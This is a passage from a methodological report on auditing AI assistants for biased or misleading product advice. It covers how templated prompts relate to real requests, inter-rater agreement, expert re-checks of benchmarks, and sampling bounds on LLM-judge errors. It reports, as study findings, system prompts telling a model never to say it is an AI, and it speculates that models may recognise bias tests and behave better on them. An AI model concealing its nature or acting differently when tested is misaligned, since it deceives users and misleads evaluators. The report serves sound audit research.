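Company A scores well ahead of the other two, yet the most probable label is the same for all three companies in both sentences. The second sentence also counts as much as the first, although the gaps between its raw scores are a tenth as large. The bias score detects small, consistent leanings well, but it doesn't show how often a user would get a different answer.

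In the real data, Google had the highest score of any company, at +0.82, and Venezuela's state oil company PDVSA the lowest, at −0.59. Western companies averaged +0.045 and those from the Global South −0.023. Most names had little effect on accuracy, but the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 below average for an Ethiopian defence company and 0.10 below average for North Korea.

### Testing the generated sentences against natural ones

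Elbouanani and colleagues tested whether generated sentences give the same results as natural ones. They took 500 sentences from news articles, 593 tweets about politicians, 383 financial texts and 1,200 statements rated by fact-checkers, and replaced the name in each with a placeholder. They then generated a synthetic set for the same task and calculated every name's bias score on both sets.

For two versions of Meta's Llama-3-70B, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. Among five other models, the lowest correlation was 0.57, for Aya-32B on fact-checked statements in English. On the financial texts, which are the closest to a product audit, correlations for all seven models ranged from 0.73 to 0.95.

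These figures are high for texts with so little in common. For example, one natural financial sentence reports a small rise in a share price, while a synthetic sentence for the same task is about a company's defences against hackers. A model that favours a company in one kind of sentence evidently tends to favour it in the other.

However, GPT-5.1, which had also written the synthetic sentences, rewrote natural sentences that contained clues such as gender, geography or a specific policy to remove those clues. This was necessary because a sentence about a Texan oil company makes no sense if the company is replaced with a Danish brewery. But real texts and questions are full of such details, so the test compares generated sentences with cleaned-up natural ones.

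The correlations also don't measure whether the rates agree. Suppose an assistant omits the drawbacks of four products in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of templated answers, and in 35%, 45%, 55% and 65% of answers to real questions. The correlation is 1, but the average rate is 25% with templates and 50% in real use. Elbouanani and colleagues' standardisation removes such differences before the comparison, because it sets the average score in every sentence to zero.

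Auditors with few templates should expect lower correlations. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their scores remain sensitive to phrasing, and that a slightly more evaluative word can shift the probabilities. Averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels most of this. If the scores from any two sentences have a correlation of *r*, the averages of two separate sets of *n* sentences have an expected correlation of

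*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.05, two sets of 383 sentences would correlate at 0.95, but two sets of twelve would correlate at only 0.39.

The tasks were also quite unlike giving advice, because the models chose from a fixed list of labels and the correct label never depended on the company. A shopper who asks about a brand wants the assistant to use information about that brand, so giving different answers for two brands may be good advice. Elbouanani and colleagues warn against extending their findings to open-ended text, and they didn't test closed models such as GPT or Gemini.

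Even within the study, results changed with the task. Financial companies scored 0.103 when models rated product quality and −0.139 when they judged regulatory violations. The signs were reversed for agricultural companies, which scored −0.079 for quality and 0.101 for violations. An auditor who ran only one of these tasks and assumed the other would give similar results would have been wrong about the direction of the score for both sectors.

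### Trick tests and realistic use

Lum and colleagues studied what happens when the task changes more drastically. They use the term "trick tests" for contrived prompts without context that are meant to bring out a simple association. In their own test, they gave a model fragments such as "accountant is" and measured how likely male and female words were to come next. The test covered 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female workers.

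For comparison, they had the models write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of a fictional user with that job for product designers, and a short exercise for people learning English. The pronouns showed whether the character was male or female. The researchers wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation with each model and calculated three measures for the short test and the longer texts alike:

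- neutrality, the average of |*p*_male − *p*_female|, which is zero if each occupation is evenly split;
- skew, the average of *p*_male − *p*_female, which is positive if the model favours male characters overall;
- stereotype, the average of *p*_stereotypical − *p*_anti-stereotypical, which is positive if characters tend to have the gender that is more common in the job.

The study covered nine models, but the short test needs word probabilities that were unavailable for GPT-4 and Mixtral, which left seven for the comparison. The rank correlations between the short test and the longer tasks were:

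| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. The short test correctly identified the least biased of the three sizes of Llama 2 in three of the nine comparisons, as often as guessing would. It never identified the least biased of all seven models.

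The last result is only weak evidence against the short test, since random guessing would also miss all nine about a quarter of the time ((6/7)⁹ = 0.25). Seven models are too few to measure a correlation well. For a single correlation of 0.12, the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.7 to 0.8. The study therefore gives no reason to trust the short test, but it doesn't rule out a moderate relationship.

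More surprisingly, results from the realistic tasks hardly correlated with each other. The average correlation was 0.04 between stories and profiles, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between profiles and exercises. If that holds more widely, there is no general level of bias that a better short test could predict, and an auditor has to test each use separately.

The realistic prompts were also templates, each with a slot for the occupation. The disagreement therefore came from asking the model for a whole text instead of one word, not from using templates. Lum and colleagues also tried ten wordings of the short test and ten of each longer task on the Llama 2 models, and the correlations stayed low.

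Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' survey of 90 bias tests suggests that many have a similar weakness. Of these tests, 68% dealt only with a general-purpose model, not with any particular use of it. The researchers knew of no study of text generation that clearly linked bias in the model to bias in its uses. In 66% of the tests, the paper's authors wrote the prompts or took them from another paper, sometimes with little explanation of why they suited the new purpose.

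The scoring also often failed to match the stated aim. About a quarter of the tests checked whether text about marginalised groups was less positive than other text. But a sentence saying that a group likes partying sounds positive while expressing little respect, and many stereotypes are neutral in tone. A shopping audit would make the same mistake if it set out to find misleading advice but measured how favourable the answers were, because an answer can be accurate or wrong whatever its tone.

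The survey assessed how researchers designed their tests, not whether the results held up in use. It therefore shows that a mismatch is common, but not how much any result would change without it. In most cases, a single person classified each paper.

### Comparisons on newer models

The models Lum and colleagues tested are now old, but later studies have found similar disagreements. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) kept the scenario the same and changed only the form of the answer. In one scenario, a man and a woman leave graduate school, one to marry and adopt children and the other for a new job. In the multiple-choice version, the model must choose who did which, and the right answer is "unknown". In the other version, the model continues the story, and GPT-4 identifies who got which role.

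Across ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bias scores from the multiple-choice and story versions were uncorrelated in English and slightly negatively correlated in Korean. Within a family of models, the more capable ones tended to show less bias in multiple choice and more in stories. Models may have learned to recognise the multiple-choice question as a test of bias, though the study doesn't establish this. The models' English story scores were also close together, between 0.10 and 0.18, so any ranking of them is uncertain.

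Questionnaires can be even more misleading. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with what models did in related tasks, and found weak or negative correlations. For sexism and racism, the models that behaved worst tended to get the best scores. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that broad personality inventories predicted behaviour poorly, but questions about the specific behaviour did substantially better under the right conditions.

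Improving a test doesn't necessarily make it more predictive. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that revised commonsense tests ranked models much as the originals had, but were not substantially better at predicting performance on other tasks. Two versions of a test can agree because they share a flaw, so if an auditor writes a second set of templates and gets the same ranking, that doesn't show how the models will behave in real use.

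The clearest example involving products is *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026), which used a few short templates to ask 102 models about 42 kinds of brand. The most common answer was Nike when models were told to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when they were asked to recommend one.

| Request | Categories where the most common answer differs from "name a brand" | Answers matching the brand the same model names |
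|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend some, then pick one | 26 of 42 | 31% |

Asking a model to name a brand is a different request from asking it to recommend one, but an auditor could easily use the first to measure favouritism. The form of the answer matters too. The brand that a model named by itself appeared in 83% of its lists of recommendations, but was its final pick only 31% of the time. The brand audit by Rienecker and colleagues counted appearances in top-five lists, so its figures may overstate how often a model would recommend the market leader to a shopper who wants a single answer.

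Rates of a behaviour can also change while the task stays the same. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed in signs of race or gender. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and other models showed very little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

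An audit based on the simple prompt would have cleared these models. It also couldn't have ranked them, since they all scored near zero.

### Why the studies disagree

Elbouanani and colleagues varied the sentences within a task, while Lum and colleagues varied the task itself, so their findings can both be correct. Agreement within one task shows that the templates are a fair sample of sentences for that task. It doesn't show whether a model that labels a company's press coverage favourably will also recommend the company to a shopper. A shopping audit therefore needs evidence of agreement between tasks, which Lum and colleagues looked for, whenever its templates contain requests that shoppers don't make.

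The studies also ranked different things. Elbouanani and colleagues ranked hundreds of names within one model, while Lum and colleagues mainly ranked seven models. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that stays the same in both tests, with standard deviation s_shared, and a part that is specific to the test, with standard deviation s_test. The correlation between the two tests is then

s_shared² / (s_shared² + s_test²).

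Templates can be good enough to rank products but too crude to rank assistants, because assistants may differ less from one another. If products differ by 10 points in the shared part and the test-specific part is 5 points, the correlation is 100/125, or 0.8. If assistants differ by only 3 points in the shared part and the test-specific part is still 5 points, the correlation falls to 9/34, or 0.26. Google and PDVSA have very different reputations in the training text, whereas competing assistants are trained on similar data and may behave much alike.

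That explanation is incomplete, because Lum and colleagues also compared individual occupations within the Llama 2 models and again found no useful relationship between the short test and the longer texts. Occupations correspond to products here, so even a ranking of products may change when the task changes. Parikh's running-shoe example also suggests this.

When only the wording changes, rankings of assistants often change less than rates do, as happened with paraphrased benchmark questions. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), each of eight models' scores varied by 5 to 14 points across five equivalent questions, but even the least typical wording moved no model more than two places in the ranking. An auditor therefore has to check rankings and rates separately.

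### Checking a subset with natural prompts

None of these studies measured how often assistants mislead shoppers, so an auditor can't use their correlations. The direct check is to repeat part of the audit with real requests. In the running example, the auditor could pick 40 of the 200 products at random and collect ten real requests about each, five asking for a recommendation and five for a comparison, to match the templates. The auditor would then send each of the 400 requests to every assistant once, leaving the spelling, budget and other details unchanged. For obscure products, the auditor may have to recruit shoppers and ask them to type what they normally would, since using only products with plenty of logged questions would bias the check towards bestsellers.

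Rates are the easiest results to compare. For one assistant on these 40 products, the gap between the templated and natural rates has a margin of error of about 5 points, assuming a rate near 30% and the same standard deviations as earlier. If the assistant omits drawbacks in 30% of templated answers and 45% of natural ones, the templated rate is clearly too low. If the natural rate is 33%, the difference is within the margin of error and there is no evidence of a problem, though the true gap could still be several points.

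To check the ranking of assistants, the auditor would see whether the differences between them on the templated prompts have the same sign and roughly the same size on the 400 real requests. The margin of error for a difference between two assistants on the real requests is about 6 points, or less if they tend to fail on the same requests. A 3-point lead on the templated prompts is too small for this check to confirm or refute.

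Product rankings are harder to check because ten answers per product give noisy scores. Even if the underlying rankings were identical for both kinds of prompt, the correlation with the templated results would be only about 0.45. A correlation of 0.4 would therefore be a good result, although it looks low. The auditor should calculate this ceiling before running the check, and could reduce the noise by comparing groups, such as premium and budget brands, instead of single products.

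If the rates disagree, a third set of prompts can help find the cause. The auditor would remove the personal details from the real requests, much as Elbouanani and colleagues cleaned their natural sentences. If the cleaned requests give the same rate as the templates, the missing details explain the difference, and adding budgets and purposes to the templates may fix the problem. If the cleaned requests still give a different rate from the templates, the wording is the cause.

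If the templates' ranking of assistants also holds for real requests but their rates don't, the auditor can still publish the ranking, but should take the headline rate from the real requests. Requests for reassurance or for help after a purchase are different tasks, so the auditor would need a separate sample of real requests for each.

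## What do expert reviewers check, and how reliable are their judgements?

Real requests can show that a templated rate is too high or too low, but not whether the audit's product facts are correct or whether the LLM judge scored the answers properly. For that, auditors ask experts to review a chosen subset of the material. Saying that "experts reviewed the audit" is vague, because they may have checked the prompts, the product facts, the scores or the list of question types, and a careful check of one is little evidence that the others are sound.

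### Four objects of review

| Object | Example of a defect | Suitable reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A template asks how long the battery lasts, and the product is a kettle that plugs into the wall | Someone who shops for such products |
| Product facts or reference answer | The list of known drawbacks includes a fault that a software update has fixed | A product tester or repair technician |
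| LLM judge's score | The judge marks a drawback as omitted, although the answer mentions it in other words | A trained annotator, with a product expert for disputes |
| List of question types | No template asks about warranty claims | Customer-service staff, with a sample of real requests |

Errors in the product facts can change the measured omission rate even if the prompts and the judge are faultless. Suppose assistants omit real drawbacks in 30% of answers, but for a tenth of the products the audit lists only a drawback that the maker has since fixed. A well-informed assistant won't mention that drawback, so the judge will record an omission nearly every time. The measured rate becomes about 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 100%, or 37%.

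Product experts are well placed to catch such errors, but they are poor judges of how often shoppers ask a particular question. Suppose shoppers ask 10,000 questions about a pair of headphones, and 500 of them concern faults. A repair technician meets only people whose headphones are faulty, so the technician sees a type of question that makes up 5% of the total as if it were the only type. Customer-service staff have the same problem to a lesser degree, because few people contact them before buying.

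Experts can also mistake an unclear question for a clear one. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that domain experts who write test tasks take context for granted and leave requirements unstated. An audio engineer might likewise approve a question about codec support that few shoppers would think to ask. An auditor can ask experts which kinds of question exist and which are dangerous to answer badly, but should use a sample of real requests to estimate how often each kind occurs.

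### Cohen's kappa

Reviews usually report how often two reviewers agree, but some of that agreement happens by chance. In this invented example, two reviewers read the same 100 answers and decide whether each omits a known drawback.

| | Reviewer B: omitted | Reviewer B: mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: omitted | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Reviewer A: mentioned | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

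They agree on 80 answers. If each had chosen "omitted" for a random 30%, they would still have agreed on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

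The correction matters most when the behaviour is rare. If each reviewer marked only ten answers as omissions, with just one in common, they would agree on 82 answers, more than before. The agreement expected by chance would also be 82%, so kappa would be zero.

Low agreement may only mean that the instructions are vague, in which case better definitions will raise it. It may also mean that the audited concept has no settled meaning. For example, some people consider weight a drawback in headphones, while others see it as a sign of solid construction. The reported rate then depends on whose definition the auditor adopts. In the table, each reviewer alone would report 30%. Counting only the omissions that both reviewers marked gives 20%, and counting those that either marked gives 40%.

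High agreement between reviewers doesn't show that a definition is right, since they can agree perfectly while following the same bad instructions. An auditor who told reviewers to count only drawbacks stated in the first sentence would get a high kappa but a misleading rate.

### Reviewing prompts and question types

In *Developing a Framework for Auditing Large Language Models Using Human-in-the-Loop*, Amirizaniani, Yao and colleagues (2024) had people check prompts before using them in an audit. A small language model wrote five new versions of each of ten factual questions. Two annotators rated how well each version kept the original intent and how varied each set of five versions was. They saw only the questions, not the instructions given to the model.

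At first, kappa was 0.46 for intent and 0.62 for variety. The team considered 0.61 to 0.80 acceptable, so it rewrote the guidelines over four rounds. It replaced a seven-point scale for intent with three levels, described each in words, and defined variety by the number of near-duplicates. The annotators had noticed that the model often repeated a question with only a name changed, which made the questions look more varied than they were, and the new guidelines covered this too. Kappa rose to 0.69 for intent and 0.90 for variety.

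Part of the improvement for intent may come from the coarser scale, which gives reviewers fewer ways to differ. The figures for variety are also questionable, because they are based on ten groups and contradict each other. The paper reports a perfect score on another agreement measure, Krippendorff's alpha, even though the annotators gave the same rating only 90% of the time.

The standard for accepting prompts was fairly loose. The team required 80% of prompts to score "medium" or "high" for intent, and "medium" included questions about another aspect of the subject. That would be a problem in a study of template effects, where all versions of a prompt must have the same intent. None of the ratings measured whether anyone would ask these questions.

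Quality checks can discard realistic prompts, just as a filtering script can. *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a test made up of 1,000 requests for web pages. An LLM judge screened candidate requests for problems such as unclear intent. One of the main reasons for rejecting requests from real users was that they were single phrases with too little detail. If reviewers applied the same rule in an audit that used shopping prompts, they would reject realistic ones such as "is it worth it".

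Yang and colleagues' experts later re-examined a sample of the judge's rejections as well as its acceptances, and could overrule both. Many reviews lack this safeguard. Reviewers who see only the accepted prompts can remove bad ones but can't tell whether the filter discarded good ones.

The same project shows how to test a list of question types. A language model sorted each request into one of 54 types, and its choices matched human labels for 90.5% of a 540-request sample. The researchers checked which types the model confused and sharpened their definitions. But the model had to assign every request to one of the 54 types, so good agreement doesn't show that the list is complete. To find missing types, a shopping auditor could give reviewers a sample of real requests and a "none of these" label, then read every request given that label.

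### Expert re-checks of published test sets

Some of the best evidence on faulty reference answers comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that AI developers use to compare models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-checked all of them. Outside experts judged each question, its reference answer and its worked solution. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, to reveal where they strongly disagreed with the reference answer. Internal reviewers then weighed both kinds of evidence. For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and internal experts settled the final version.

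| Result of the re-check | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid as released | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

The 73% includes questions that were not necessarily faulty. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and "uncertain" often means reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to decide.

The test scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points, on text questions whose wording or answer had changed. It rose by 10 points on the full set of text questions. If the changed questions account for the whole gain, they make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives the same figure for four of the other six models with reported scores. Some of the changes only corrected notation, so the share of questions that had a wrong answer may be lower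 than 26%.

In preparation for a study of how models reason, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 multi-step physics questions from the same exam. The reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them.

The score gains in the larger re-check may be somewhat inflated, because the team chose questions for closer review partly based on whether the models disagreed with the reference answer. The team works for Alibaba, which makes some of the models it tested, but the results show no obvious favouritism. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points on the full set, and the other companies' models gained 7.8 to 11.5.

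Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used an AI agent to look for faults on a much larger scale. It examined 34,285 tasks from 168 test sets and reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. Some of its fault categories correspond to what reviewers check in a shopping audit. An instruction fault might be a prompt that asks for sorted records without giving the order the test requires. An evaluation fault might be a wrong reference answer, or a test that rejects a correct program because its output lacks a final line break.

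Reviewers manually checked 56 major findings from the agent and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. The maintainers of one set of command-line tasks had independently proposed fixes for 21 problems, and the agent found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. The 25.7% figure therefore includes some false alarms and omits some real faults.

The share of tasks with major problems was 13.2% in mathematics, where most answers are numbers, and 42.2% in safety, where scoring often relies on LLM judges and detailed criteria. A shopping audit resembles the safety tests more than the mathematics tests. The agent examined only existing tasks, so it couldn't find kinds of questions that a test set had left out.

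### Reviewing scores and labels

In *Asking but Missing*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide a well-designed check of automated labels. They studied language models that write programs to answer questions about data. Each model could ask for clarification before writing a program, and an automated pipeline then diagnosed why programs still failed. For example, a model might never have asked the crucial question, or might have received too vague an answer.

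Two annotators diagnosed 120 of these failures, 30 from each of four models, without seeing the pipeline's labels. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78. After they resolved their disagreements, their labels matched the pipeline's in 101 cases (84%). The 84% isn't comparable to the kappa because it isn't corrected for chance. In another check in the same paper, raw agreement of 88.3% corresponded to a kappa of 0.81.

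Most of the disagreement between the annotators and the pipeline was over whether a model had failed to ask the crucial question or had asked it and received too little information. This did not change the main finding that failing to ask was the most common cause, at 57% under the annotators' labels and 60% under the pipeline's. However, the sample contained only failures. A similar check in a shopping audit would cover only the answers that the judge had marked as omitting a drawback, so it would not find omissions that the judge had missed.

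In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate review to audit the system prompts (the background instructions a developer gives a model) of 88 commercial AI applications. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out passages that seemed to protect users or work against them, and sorted them under eight headings such as privacy and truthfulness. Six trained annotators removed weak candidates and could add passages the model had missed. Three experts then made the final decisions, and a passage kept the label "problematic" only if all three agreed.

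The final data contain 2,346 protective entries and 74 problematic ones, and 38.6% of the applications had at least one problematic instruction. One such instruction tells the model never to say that it is an AI.

Requiring unanimity helps protect companies from false accusations, but it misses real problems. Suppose each expert independently recognises a problematic instruction 80% of the time and wrongly objects to a harmless one 10% of the time. All three would then object to 0.1% of harmless instructions and 51% of problematic ones. The three experts decided together, however, so their judgements were not independent. One persuasive expert can win over the others, and the paper doesn't report how the experts would have voted before the discussion.

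The experts also set aside 44 entries as a "gray area", including an instruction never to suggest ending the conversation. Counting these as problematic would have raised the total from 74 to 118. Lin and colleagues were right to report them separately, because the difference shows how much the result depends on what reviewers count as problematic.

There is little evidence that the annotators' judgements are reliable. Before the main work, they labelled the same 20 passages with an agreement of 0.933, but the paper doesn't specify whether this is kappa or a simple percentage. Each annotator then worked on a different set of system prompts, so there is no measure of agreement for the main audit. The annotators also saw the model's proposed labels and reasons as they worked, which may have influenced their judgements.

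### Reviewer bias and its remedies

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how strongly a model's suggestions affect reviewers. They recruited 410 online workers to label quotations from community discussions, mainly about health and vaccination, with five people labelling each quotation. Only some of the workers saw labels suggested by a language model.

| Measure, for GPT-4's labels | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions shown |
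|---|---|---|
| Labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's apparent accuracy (F1 score) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The model's labels were the same in both columns. A rare label, for people who based their vaccination decisions on data, went from 4 uses to 19. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI didn't remove the effect. The suggestions didn't save time either. People who saw them took longer, partly because they also had to rate them.

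The participants were online workers doing a subjective task, and the researchers leave open whether experts would be less susceptible to suggestion. Still, an auditor who shows reviewers the judge's score and asks whether it is correct may get high agreement even if the judge is unreliable. Reviewers will also agree more with each other, since they all see the same score.

A simple remedy is to hide the model's score until reviewers have recorded their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to infer facts about speakers from what they say, did this and then had an expert resolve the disagreements. The model was still useful because it sometimes caught examples that people had overlooked, such as a remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

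Reviewing only disagreements saves a lot of work, but it misses errors that the person and the model share. *A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar gap because it checked an answer key by hand only when at most one model had answered the question correctly. These checks found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. If two or more models had chosen the same wrong answer as the key, the question would have escaped review. An auditor can reduce this risk by also reviewing a random sample of the cases where everyone agrees.

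People who review their own items have a different problem, because they know what they meant. Someone who writes "Is {product} worth the money?" may mean to ask how the product compares with similar ones, while a reader may take it as a question about running costs. Asking the writer whether the item is clear won't reveal this ambiguity. A better check is to have two outsiders who haven't seen the writer's notes write down what they think the shopper wants to know, then compare their answers.

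Fatigue is harder to judge from the published evidence. Yang and colleagues say that reviewers' labels drift as they tire when they must choose among 54 similar types, but they don't measure the drift. The workload in a shopping audit is large enough to make such drift plausible. At one minute each, the 28,800 responses in the running example would take one person 480 hours, and even a 5% sample would take 24 hours. Shuffling the responses would keep tiredness from affecting one assistant or template more than another. The auditor could also repeat some responses late in the work to check whether reviewers still gave them the same score. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in questions on which nearly everyone had agreed beforehand, and people failed 11.6% of these checks.

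A sound way to check the scores in a shopping audit would be to have two people label each sampled response without seeing the judge's score, the assistant's name or each other's answers. A third person would then settle the disagreements. The auditor should calculate kappa from the original labels, because adjudication leaves only one label per response. Publishing the original labels would let readers see how much the headline rate would change if the disputed cases were decided the other way. Adjudicators should be able to leave a case undecided, as Zhai and colleagues did with 689 exam questions, because forcing a decision would hide the experts' failure to agree.

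## How far can a reviewed sample bound the errors of the whole audit?

A 5% sample of the running example covers 1,440 responses and leaves 27,360 unread. If the auditor chose the sample at random, the errors found in it can be used to bound the errors in the rest. The bound applies only to the kind of error the reviewers looked for, so checking scores can bound the scoring errors but gives no information about questions the audit left out.

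### Random samples and the rule of three

Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen responses and find no scoring errors. If the true share of errors is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

If reviewers find no errors in a large sample of size *n*, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. If reviewers find *k* errors, the exact limit is the error rate *p* at which a sample of that size would have a 5% chance of containing *k* or fewer errors.

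| Responses checked | Upper limit if none are wrong | Upper limit if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 27.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A single error in the sample raises the limit by more than half. If an auditor corrects that error and then reports the sample as clean, the reported limit will be too low, because the correction does not improve the unread responses. The size of the audit hardly affects the limit. A clean sample of 150 gives a limit of about 2% whether it comes from 7,200 responses or 288,000.

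A sample can also look clean because reviewers missed errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a count of zero. If reviewers notice only four out of five scoring errors, the auditor should divide the limit by 0.8, which raises it from 2.0% to 2.5%.

### ChoiceEval's check of its extracted answers

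Rienecker and colleagues had a person check the top-five lists that GPT-4o extracted for the ChoiceEval brand audit, using a random sample of 15 questions per topic. The reviewer agreed with every list in the sample after variant names were merged.

Each of the ten topics has 207 questions, so randomly taking 15 from each gives every question the same chance of selection, and the auditor can pool the topics without weights. If none of the 150 sampled questions has an error, the upper limit on the overall share of wrong lists is about 2%. For any one topic, where the sample is only 15 questions, the limit is about 18%. If 36 of an assistant's 207 laptop lists were wrong, a random sample of 15 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

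Calculating a separate limit for a subgroup is normal practice in drug safety, where *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it for age and gender groups. But the chance that at least one limit is wrong grows with the number of limits. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends an exact formula over the rule of three when researchers want a different level of confidence. To be 95% confident that all ten topic limits hold at once, an auditor would replace 0.05 with 0.005 in the equation above, which would raise each topic's limit to about 30%.

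The difference matters because ChoiceEval's main results are for single topics. DeepSeek included Marriott in 42.5% of its hotel lists. If up to 18% of those lists were wrong, and every error went the same way, the correct figure could be anywhere from 24% to 61%. The real error is probably far smaller, since picking brand names out of a numbered list is easy for GPT-4o and the results in the other nine topics were clean, but 15 questions alone wouldn't establish that.

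Rienecker and colleagues don't specify which assistant's responses the reviewer read. This could matter because Gemini gave direct recommendations less often than GPT, and it is harder to extract a top five from an indirect answer. If the reviewer read mostly GPT's responses, the 2% limit wouldn't cover Gemini's. The limit also applies to the lists after a person had cleaned them, so an auditor who skipped the manual merging couldn't rely on it.

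Neither the 2% nor the 18% measures whether travellers would ask these questions, because the reviewer only compared lists with responses.

### Flagged items and known selection probabilities

Auditors often send reviewers the most striking responses, or those on which two LLM judges disagree. Reviewers find many errors per hour this way, but auditors can't use the error rate among these responses to estimate the rate across the whole audit.

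Suppose a script flags 720 of one assistant's 7,200 responses as doubtful. Reviewers check 150 of the flagged responses and find 45 scoring errors, or 30%. Applying that rate to all 7,200 responses would give 2,160 errors. If the other 6,480 responses contain few errors, the true number is much smaller. If the judge makes confident mistakes that the script can't detect, the true number could be larger.

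Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to classify how common a side effect is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

The auditor can fix this by also drawing a random sample from the unflagged responses. Suppose reviewers check 150 of those and find three errors, or 2%. The flagged group is a tenth of the total, so the overall error share is

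0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%.

Adding the two samples together would give 48 errors in 300, or 16%, but that figure gives too much weight to the tenth of the responses that supplied half the sample.

Statisticians call this a stratified sample. Inverse-probability weighting gives the same result by counting each reviewed response as the number of responses it represents. A flagged response had a 150 in 720 chance of selection, so it represents 4.8 responses, while an unflagged one represents 43.2. The estimated number of errors is 45 × 4.8 + 3 × 43.2, or about 346, which is again 4.8% of 7,200.

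Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged responses, because each additional error found there would add 43 errors to the estimate, while one found among the flagged responses would add only five. An auditor who wants a precise overall rate should therefore check more unflagged responses than flagged ones, even though reading so many correct scores feels like wasted effort. In this example, the best split of 300 checks is about 80 flagged and 220 unflagged.

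Weighting works only if every response had some chance of being selected for review and the auditor knows that chance. If reviewers saw only flagged responses, the others had no chance of selection, and no weight can represent them. Weighting also fails if a researcher browsed the results and picked out interesting cases, because the selection probabilities are unknown.

### Templates first, then filled items

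Defects in prompts and product facts tend to come in groups. In the running example, an ambiguous template spoils all 200 of its items, a twelfth of the total. A wrong entry in the list of a product's drawbacks affects that product's 12 items, and therefore 144 responses across the four assistants.

Reading all 12 templates takes a few minutes and leaves no sampling error for faults in their wording. Checking the drawbacks of all 200 products at five minutes each would take about 17 hours, compared with 480 hours for reading every response. The auditor should do both checks before sampling anything, and repair any faults before sending the prompts to the assistants.

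A template can read well and still fail for some products, such as when it asks about a kettle's battery life. The auditor should therefore also check a random sample of filled items. Finding no defects in 60 items, five from each template, limits the overall share of defective items to about 5%. It is only weak evidence about any single template, because one that fails for 40% of products would still pass all five checks 8% of the time.

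The sample has to cover the templates. Suppose an auditor picks three of the 12 at random, checks 50 items from each, and finds no faults. If the 150 items were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 2% on the error rate. But if faults affect whole templates, the auditor has made only three observations. Even if six of the 12 templates were defective, a random choice of three would miss them all 9% of the time.

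When an audit has thousands of templates, the auditor can only review a sample of them. The auditor should draw that sample at random, check one or two items from each template, and count templates instead of items when calculating the limit on wording faults.

### Correcting the judge's scores

A reviewed sample can both bound the judge's errors and correct the headline rate for them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that combines a large set of machine predictions with a small set of trusted labels. In an audit, the predictions are the judge's scores and the trusted labels come from experts.

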